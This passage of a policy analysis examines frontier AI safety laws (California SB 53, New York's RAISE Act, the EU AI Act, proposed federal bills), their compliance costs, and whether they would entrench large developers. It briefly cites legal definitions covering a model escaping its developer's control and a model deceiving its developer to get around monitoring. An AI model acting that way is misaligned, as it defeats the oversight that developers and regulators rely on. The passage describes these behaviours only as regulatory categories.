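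| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main relief | Light duties below the revenue threshold | Light duties below the revenue threshold | Less documentation for open models without systemic risk |

### What developers must do

Both state laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

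The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it prevents theft of the model. The developer chooses the content, but the state can fine it for failing to follow its own framework, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. To limit this, New York's amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. In either state, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

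Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A smaller developer could write one in an afternoon, since it only has to list the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains all the required information is enough.

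Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This could matter a great deal, because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it. In California a developer can set a different "reasonable" schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a frontier model is reportable only if it results in death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A company can usually keep a near miss quiet, such as a theft it notices before anyone uses the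 model, even though a safety agency would want to know about it.

Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. A smaller one that broke these rules might still be liable under another law.

New York's law also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the developer's major owners and the people a regulator can contact. The developer must also pay a "pro rata" share of the regulator's costs, but the act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the new office costs $10 million a year and ten companies split that equally, a company with $500 million in revenue pays $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, while one with $50 billion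 pays 0.002%. Basing the shares on revenue would be fairer to the smaller companies, because every company would pay the same percentage. The department can choose the method when it writes its rules.

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California, or 0.002% of revenue, and $1.5 billion in the EU, 1,500 times as much. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is harshest for small providers relative to their revenue. €15 million is more than 3% of revenue for any company below €500 million, and 30% for a company with €50 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay anything close to that, but its lawyers will still have to consider the risk.

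### From disclosure to approval before release

Current state laws mostly require disclosure. Federal proposals go much further, requiring someone other than the developer to test the model and letting the government stop its release.

California nearly took the first of these steps. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own frameworks, but delayed them until 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry could grow. Lawmakers later dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

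The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, and it lets the European Commission run its own evaluations and restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one with outside audits, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

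*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three stronger bills proposed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and in what happens if the government doesn't act.

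| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the model | Government control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Enacted | Developer | None |
| EU AI Act | Enacted | Developer, and the Commission can test too | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
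| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Outside testers, and evaluators inside labs | Can block risky training |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets binding standards and can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent verification organizations | Must approve each model before release |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

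If the regulator is slow or short of experts, a licensing rule holds up nearly every model, because each one must wait for approval. A power to block lets nearly every model through in the same situation, because a model can be released unless the regulator acts. A developer facing a weak regulator would therefore much prefer SAFE or FRONTIER to MONITOR.

The SAFE AI Act is still the strongest of the three in most other respects, as Hashim and colleagues argue. Government evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who said the bill "brings in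 an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this industry.

Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, proposed a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is only an outline for legislation, so the details that would determine its cost, such as which companies count as frontier labs, are still open.

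### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates are for a different kind of rule. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that manual compliance will become unworkable and that software will have to do it. They cite two figures for the EU AI Act:

| Estimate | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system | Laurer and colleagues, 2021 | An AI system under the act as first proposed |
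| Up to €400,000 | Koh and colleagues, 2024 | Some types of AI system |

Neither figure is an estimate for frontier models, because both date from 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal that year concentrated on "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants.

The 17% figure also gives implausible results when applied to a frontier model, whose compliance costs it doesn't measure. For a €200,000 hiring tool, 17% is €34,000, which is a believable price for documentation and checks. For a $1 billion training run, it would be $170 million, but the length of a safety framework doesn't grow in proportion to the computing power used to train the model.

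Some writers think good rules cost developers little or even help them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that companies report faster development under well-designed governance and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. He compares these rules to environmental standards, which he credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That is a generous reading of the history. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that regulation costs companies little than that it benefits them. The evidence also comes from factories, and AI developers may be different.

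In the absence of real data, invented figures can give a sense of scale. Suppose that each year, every developer employs ten people on compliance at $400,000 each, including overheads, and pays $1 million for outside evaluations and lawyers. Compliance would then cost each developer $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 5% |
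| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

This is the fixed-cost problem that small EHR vendors had, with larger numbers. But the top two rows don't apply under the American laws, which exempt companies of that size from the expensive duties. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue might spend $50,000, or 0.1% of revenue, on its short reports. Companies just above the threshold pay the largest share, about 1%. Under California's original $100 million threshold, the largest share would have been 5%. Raising the threshold removed most of the potential burden on mid-sized developers, but it left some capable ones with hardly any duties.

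Revenue may also be the wrong thing to compare compliance costs with, since many AI developers spend far more than they earn. A $5 million compliance bill is about 3.6% of the cost of the illustrative $140 million training run above, and a company that can afford that run can almost certainly afford to comply.

The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than $5 million. Large developers were doing much of the work before the law required it, as the California legislature said in the text of SB 53. Their extra cost is mainly for careful legal review, because a careless sentence can now lead to a fine. A company that hadn't written a framework would have to start from scratch. Matching state rules help both kinds of company, because one framework can serve California and New York. Both states may also accept incident reports that follow an equivalent federal standard.

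If developers had to test new models and get approval before releasing them, the delay could cost much more than the tests. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $5 billion a year. If it has to wait 60 days for approval, it loses about $820 million in sales, or more than 160 times the $5 million. Unlike the cost of paperwork, which is fixed, this loss grows with the company's sales. A small company would lose less money, but a two-month wait could put it out of business if it has only one product and six months of cash.

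None of the cost figures above covers the three federal proposals. Most of their cost would depend on details such as how long a review takes and whether every model update needs a new one. Developers update their models often, so requiring a new review each time would be very expensive.

### Compliance so far

The public record is still small. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and New York's until 2028. Both will combine and anonymize the reports and leave out trade secrets and anything that could compromise security. The underlying reports are exempt from public records laws. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep readers from guessing which company had an incident.

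Even the number of covered companies is uncertain, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to register. A reasonable starting list is the six companies in a recent White House agreement: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. All have revenue well above $500 million, but it is harder to confirm from outside whether each has trained a model above the computing threshold. Microsoft, Amazon and a few large Chinese developers could bring the total to a dozen or more. New York's disclosure statements should give regulators the first proper list in 2027.

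The White House agreement may also produce the first outside checks. The six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditor deadline is about three years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have started. However, the agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

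## Would AI safety rules entrench the largest developers?

Disclosure laws like California's and New York's will probably do little to entrench the largest AI developers. Requiring government approval before each release could entrench them much more, especially if reviews are slow or no downloadable model can pass. The effect of mandatory testing depends mostly on who pays for the tests and how long they take.

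A fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one, as people who cite health records as a precedent say. But that cost explained only a small part of the concentration among hospital vendors, and AI rules lack most of the features that explained more of it.

### Health records and frontier AI compared

| Feature | Health records | Frontier AI | Compared with health records, entrenchment is |
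|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays buyers to choose approved products | Yes, up to $44,000 per physician from Medicare | No | Less likely, though new firms get no boost either |
| Deadlines for buyers | Yes, with penalties from 2015 | No, only developers have deadlines | Less likely |
| Duties that ignore the vendor's size | Yes | Not in California or New York; in the EU, above a computing threshold | Less likely under the state laws |
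| Switching costs | Very high | Low for simple uses, higher for customized ones | Less likely for now |
| Network effects | Strong, through record exchange | Weak between customers | Less likely for now |
| Merging customers | Hospital mergers helped Epic | No comparable wave | Less likely |
| Cost of a competitive product | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $140 million for one training run at the state threshold, and more for the next model | More likely, with or without safety rules |

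AI safety laws don't bring a new developer any customers, so they are unlikely to produce the boom in small vendors that followed HITECH.

Government purchasing could recreate some of the pressure HITECH put on buyers. If federal agencies bought AI only from developers whose models had passed a particular test, any developer without a pass, however small, would lose those agencies as customers. The effect would be much larger if the government also required its contractors to use models that had passed.

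AI customers can still switch suppliers fairly easily, whereas a hospital can't replace its EHR in a few months when the price rises. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of the price of the models it used. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026).

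But Harvey is an AI company, and an insurer or a government department would find the same move much harder. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, point out that customers build workflows, prompt libraries and other software around a particular model. Customers' switching costs will rise as they build more.

One law firm gains little when another chooses the same model, so AI has nothing quite like the exchange of records between Epic's customers. That could change if companies let their AI agents deal with other companies' agents, and if agents from the same developer work together more smoothly. A company would then have a reason to choose the developer its suppliers and customers used. Epic gained in the same way from poor exchange of records between vendors.

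### The AI market today

By October 2026, four developers had frontier models. According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), Meta had just joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a model called Muse Wonder. If the four split the whole market equally, its HHI would be 2,500, well into the highly concentrated range, and unequal shares would make it higher.

No market-share series for AI is as good as the one KLAS keeps for hospitals, but Vercel publishes useful figures from its AI Gateway, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 56% of the gateway's tokens (small chunks of text) in August 2026 but received only 14% of estimated spending. Closed models therefore cost about eight times as much per token (86/44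 divided by 14/56).

If four closed developers split their 86% of the spending equally, they would contribute about 1,850 points to the HHI. The market as a whole is probably more concentrated, because programmers who use a gateway can switch models easily and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from developers. But more than four companies sell closed models, so the true figure is uncertain.

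A high HHI may also mean less here than it did for hospitals, because competitors catch up quickly. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Patience argues that even open-weight models with few customers limit what the leading developers can charge, because those developers' customers could leave, as Harvey did.

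Safety laws can't have caused much of the present concentration, since the first American one took effect only in January 2026. The cost of computing power is a better explanation. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (*Beyond Monoliths*, 2025) argue that this cost keeps most organizations from building frontier general-purpose models, and that data and skilled staff are scarce. Several of them work for Martian, which sells software for choosing between models, so they have a commercial reason to dislike a market with a few giant ones. But few people would dispute that most companies can't afford frontier training.

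### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's. The leading AI developers have invited accusations of it by asking for regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported the California and New York laws and the Illinois bill, and then called for mandatory outside testing. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

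David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, called Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who report his comments in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

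Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only for certain kinds of threat, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill arguably made it even harder to prevent a dangerous release, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*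 (2026).

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues from the left that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of safety and consumer groups likewise asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right. A bill could require evaluations that only large companies can easily afford and still leave the government nearly powerless to stop those companies' models. EHR certification had both problems to some degree, since it cost small vendors a lot and often failed to show whether the software worked.

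The evidence about motives is mixed. Macedoni and Weinberger's lobbying data suggest that large firms often support rules that hurt smaller competitors. But a company seeking only protection would probably want one federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits, and Amodei asks for neither in his November essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. The leaked draft would have given states less freedom, so Anthropic's lobbying deserves more attention than its essays.

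The treatment of open-weight models is a better test, because they are the lowest-priced competition the leading developers face. If those developers were working together to shut out competitors, they would presumably want Washington to restrict open weights. Instead, Google and OpenAI joined Microsoft, Nvidia and many others in signing a letter asking it not to. Willison counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. Some signatories profit from open models, since Nvidia sells chips to run them and the cloud companies rent out those chips. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban.

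Incumbents may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect to benefit from the rules, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each motive matters. But the effect on competition depends mostly on details anyone can check, such as who has to comply and how long approval takes.

### Does the "long tail" have to comply?

Current American law places almost no obligations on the developers of the small custom models in Sacks's long tail. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters takes a strong open-weight model and trains it further on its own data. Cisco, Reddit and the coding company Cursor are trying variations of this. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so retraining all 816 billion parameters of Meta's latest open-weight model on 100 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²³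 operations. That is 1/200 of the threshold in California and New York, and 1/20 of the lower European threshold.

The answer would change if a law counted the computing power used to train the original model toward the total of whoever modified it. Every company that customized a large open model could then count as a frontier developer. This would be a serious drafting mistake, because the company may not know how the original developer trained or tested the model.

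Sacks's argument about fixed thresholds is stronger. Anthropic's draft bill classified models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. If computing prices halve every two years, it will cost $3.5 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford.

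Anthropic's published framework, as distinct from the draft bill, partly addresses this concern. Anthropic says a government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The framework also uses measures of company size. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations, or $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending. Whether the law says "or" or requires both a large model and a large company probably matters more for competition than the exact number of operations. With "or", a start-up with no revenue has to comply as soon as it trains a big enough model. If the law requires both, the start-up is exempt.

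### How exempt firms could still pay

A small company can be exempt from the law and still face its requirements in a contract. Once large developers have published safety frameworks and risk summaries, a bank may start asking every AI supplier for the same documents. A small developer would then have to write documents that OpenAI already has.

Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue has 30 corporate customers, and each sends a different safety questionnaire every year that takes 40 hours to answer. At $100 an hour, those 1,200 hours cost the start-up $120,000 a year, or 2.4% of its revenue, because of a law that doesn't apply to it. If it builds on a covered developer's model, it can attach that developer's report and save some of the work, which gives it a reason to buy from a big developer. European websites made a similar choice when they dropped small vendors and kept Google.

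*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Liability helps small firms by sparing them approval queues and annual filings, but it can also favor large ones. A customer worried about a $100 million lawsuit will want a supplier that has insurance or could pay its share, and insurers may charge a new company more because they know little about it. The EU's strict product-liability rules start on December 9, 2026, so there may soon be some evidence on this. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, so small firms would still bear whatever burden liability creates.

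### Predictions for three kinds of rule

Each prediction is a rough judgment of the chance that a rule would raise the four leading developers' combined share of AI spending by at least five percentage points within five years, compared with having no such rule.

| Rule | Chance | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 5% | Buyers demand the same documents from exempt firms; lawmakers drop the revenue threshold | Buyers accept a short standard form from small suppliers |
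| Required testing | 20% | Few qualified evaluators; a new test for every update | Public funding; tests that many evaluators can run |
| Approval before release | 50% | Long queues; a standard that open-weight models can't meet | A firm time limit; review only of models beyond the current frontier |

Disclosure costs too little to change much, and smaller companies are mostly exempt.

Testing costs more, but a well-funded challenger could afford it, so money is probably not the main problem. If an outside evaluation costs $2 million and a developer releases four models a year, it pays $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.016% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

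Small developers worry more about the supply of evaluators. If only a few organizations can test for biological or cyber risks, the largest developers will be their best customers and may reserve most of their time. A newcomer could then wait months to have a finished model tested, so a testing rule would in effect be an approval rule with a long queue. A similar delay occurred on a small scale in 2014, when certified EHR products arrived late and the government had to relax its deadline.

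The effect of an approval requirement on competition depends more on whether all developers wait equally long than on how long they wait. Suppose a challenger's new model would be the best available for 120 days before the leaders matched it. If everyone waits 60 days for approval, the challenger still leads for 120 days, only later. But if the challenger waits 150 days while the leaders wait 60, it loses 90 days of that lead.

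The challenger could easily wait longer for approval, because its staff would be preparing their first application and the reviewers would be seeing its methods for the first time. If Hashim and colleagues are right that the MONITOR Act formalizes current practice, the leading developers would already have some experience with what it requires. They could also keep selling their approved models while they waited, whereas a new company with one product would have nothing to sell.

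Amodei compares the testing he wants to aircraft certification. Skeptics can reply that two companies make most of the world's large airliners. But developing an airliner costs many billions of dollars, so there would probably be few manufacturers even without certification. Advanced AI is also expensive to develop, which makes it hard to say how much an approval requirement would add to concentration.

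Approval could also make the market less concentrated. Amodei suggests a 60- to 90-day wait before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would mainly slow the leading developer. If the leader were 180 days ahead and lost 75 days with each generation of models, its followers would catch up within three generations if they didn't have to wait too. If they faced the same wait on reaching the same level, the gap would stay about the same.

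### Open-weight developers

Approval is the rule most likely to hurt open-weight developers, more because they can't control a model after release than because of the cost. A closed developer can argue that its model is safe because the company monitors use, blocks suspicious accounts and can switch the model off. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the model, and users can train the safeguards out of it. Any standard that gives credit for such controls is therefore harder for open-weight models to meet, and above some level of capability it could amount to a ban on them.

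That would remove the main limit on what closed developers can charge. If four closed developers of equal size took the 14% of spending that went to open-weight models in Vercel's data, the HHI would rise from about 1,850 to 2,500. Customers would also pay far more, because the closed models cost about eight times as much per token. Many would use fewer tokens or choose a cheaper closed model, so their spending would rise less than eightfold.

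An American rule might not have this effect if customers could still use foreign models. Meta could not publish its next open-weight model, but a business could download a Chinese one instead. The rule would then hurt American open-weight developers without helping closed developers much. Lawmakers who noticed this would be tempted to restrict the use of foreign models too, and that combination would cause more entrenchment than any other policy discussed here.

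The safety argument for treating open-weight models differently is still strong, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, preventing that would matter far more than avoiding higher prices. But most open-weight models are nowhere near that dangerous. Regulators could limit the damage to competition by basing refusals on specific capabilities a model has shown in tests, rather than on its openness.

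### Firms about to cross a threshold

The $500 million revenue threshold probably won't stop many companies from growing. If crossing it costs a company $5 million a year and the company earns 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $10 million of extra revenue to cover the cost. It would be better off staying just below the threshold only if it expected to end the year between $500 million and $510 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about ten days.

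Requiring approval would widen the range of annual revenue in which a company would rather stay small. If the same company expected a new model to add $250 million a year in revenue, a 60-day wait would cost it about $41 million in sales and $20.5 million in margin. With the $5 million for compliance, the range would run from $500 million to about $551 million. A fast-growing company would still pass through that range in less than two months. Slower-growing companies might stay below the threshold, as some did under Sarbanes-Oxley.

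The threshold may matter more for decisions to sell the company. A lab with $400 million in revenue that expects to need a compliance department, an outside evaluator and a government relations office could instead sell itself to a developer that already has all three. Because California counts the revenue of affiliates, a start-up could also become a "large" developer as soon as a big company took control of it. Requiring approval before release would give the lab another reason to sell, but it would probably have many others, starting with access to computing power, so safety rules would rarely decide the matter.

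### Designs that could limit entrenchment

Graduated duties reduce the jump at the threshold. A developer could publish a short report at first, add outside tests of its most capable model at $500 million in revenue, and take on the full set of duties at several billion. This would cost little to adopt and would help the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because its developer has few customers. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting small companies from paperwork but not from tests for the worst risks, though they would then need another way to pay for the tests.

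Public funding is the best way to pay for evaluations. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. As with EHR testing, this arrangement would give evaluators a reason to be lenient and add a cost for small developers.

If a dozen developers each needed $8 million of testing a year, the total would be $96 million. The government could recover that with a levy on revenue. If the developers' combined revenue were $120 billion, the levy would be 0.08%:

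| Developer's revenue | Pays for its own tests | Pays a revenue levy |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $8 million | $400,000 |
| $50 billion | $8 million | $40 million |

The levy removes nearly all of the fixed cost that Sacks complains about, and $40 million is still very little for a company with $50 billion in revenue. But the levy would do more harm than good if the government provided too few testers, because a small developer that could have hired a private evaluator would have to wait in a public queue. The government should therefore pay for enough testers, or let developers use an approved private one when the public testers miss a deadline.

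Mutual recognition lets one government accept another's tests. If four governments each required their own test of a developer's four models, at $2 million per model, the developer would pay $32 million a year instead of $8 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, recognition would cut the cost from 6.4% of revenue to 1.6%. Large developers would save the same amount, but it would be a much smaller share of their revenue. The main risk is that developers would take every model to the most lenient tester, so governments would have to agree on what a test must cover before accepting each other's results.

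A single federal law that overrides the states also avoids duplicate tests, but it removes the stronger state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for being much more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those details, developers could escape the state rules years before the federal ones worked. EHR vendors had a single national certificate from the start, and their market became concentrated anyway.

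Portability makes it easier for customers to leave. An AI customer would need to be able to take its prompts, training examples, test results and records of what its agents had done, all in a format that another developer's system could use. Closed developers would not have to hand over the model. Making this data portable would take them little work now, but might take a lot once they had built incompatible systems. Congress ran into this problem with health records because it banned information blocking only after most hospitals had bought their software.

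Portability might also make vendors more careful. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer that can't leave has less reason to monitor its vendor, so the vendor does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, cutting a switching-cost parameter from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. Strong independent audits lower it to zero in that example, even if switching costs stay high. The numbers are invented and the model has only one vendor, so it can't predict market shares. But it suggests that audits improve safety more than portability does, and that the main reason to require portability is competition.

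Of these designs, public funding would do the most to offset the cost of testing, and portability would do the most to reduce lock-in. Neither would help an open-weight developer that couldn't get approval, or give a start-up the money for a frontier training run.

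## Would a more concentrated AI industry be easier or harder to oversee?

A more concentrated AI industry would be easier to inspect but harder to punish, and on balance probably slightly harder to oversee, except where the risk is a catastrophe that a single model could cause. But perhaps only a dozen developers build frontier models today, so cutting that number to four would help regulators less than hiring more staff and getting a clear legal right to examine models before release.

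### Fewer developers to inspect

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has about 40 people working on AI safety. If a dozen developers each release four models a year, the office has 48 models to examine and fewer than one official per model. With four developers releasing models at the same rate, it would have 16 models and about 2.5 officials per model. At the illustrative price of $2 million per evaluation used earlier, testing all 16 would cost $32 million, compared with $96 million for all 48.

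The saving is real, but the extra cost of better tests could easily cancel it out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Inspecting only the leaders also gives limited protection, because other developers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Watching four closed developers would therefore give a regulator about half a year's useful warning before anyone could download a similar capability, but it wouldn't give the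 regulator control over that capability's release.

### One large failure or several smaller ones

A flaw in a dominant product reaches more people. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had properly tested it. But with more developers, there are more chances that one of them releases a flawed product. Suppose 100 million people use AI, and each developer has a 10% chance a year of releasing a seriously flawed model.

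| Illustrative outcome in one year | One developer | Five equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of users affected | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of at least one flawed model | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that flaws affect every user | 10% | 0.001% |

Ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, do the same damage on average whether there is one developer or five. With one developer, though, the damage comes all at once and nobody has an unaffected product to switch to. A catastrophe that a single bad model could cause is about four times as likely with five developers as with one.

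The table assumes that developers are equally careful and that their mistakes are unrelated. If developers copy each other's training methods, they will share some flaws, and the figures for five developers will move closer to those for one. Competition could also change the 10% figure.

### Racing and spending on safety

Competition may push developers to release models before they have tested them properly. Each might prefer that everyone took longer, but none wants to be the only one to wait. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this could become a race to the bottom. To help prevent such a race, OpenAI makes an unusual promise in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

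In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). But having fewer developers wouldn't necessarily slow development, since two closely matched companies could race as hard as ten. The pressure to move fast would ease mainly if one developer were far enough ahead to use some of its lead for testing, and even then Chinese developers would be trying to catch up.

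A dominant developer would also have more money for safety research, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical paper from October, gives some reasons to doubt that it would spend the money that way. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business can add its own safety training before the businesses compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the business that uses the AI, not the provider.

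Each business tops up the provider's work until its total safety training reaches

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces it, λ is the price of training data, and A is how much a business's profit falls when its costs rise. Competition affects A because a business with fewer accidents can take customers from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry as a whole does.

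If there are m businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, then A exceeds the level that would maximize the industry's joint profit by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five businesses and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. With β at 1, each business aims for about 53% more safety training than it would if they all coordinated to maximize profit. This is the basis for Tsoy's finding that downstream competition generally raises investment.

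The finding compares rivals with the same number of businesses acting together, so it doesn't show that adding rivals makes each one safer. With the same γ and β, going from two businesses to ten lowers each one's target by about a third, because lower profits reduce the financial return on safety. With enough businesses, total investment rises again, because the provider's training benefits all of them and the provider collects a fee from each.

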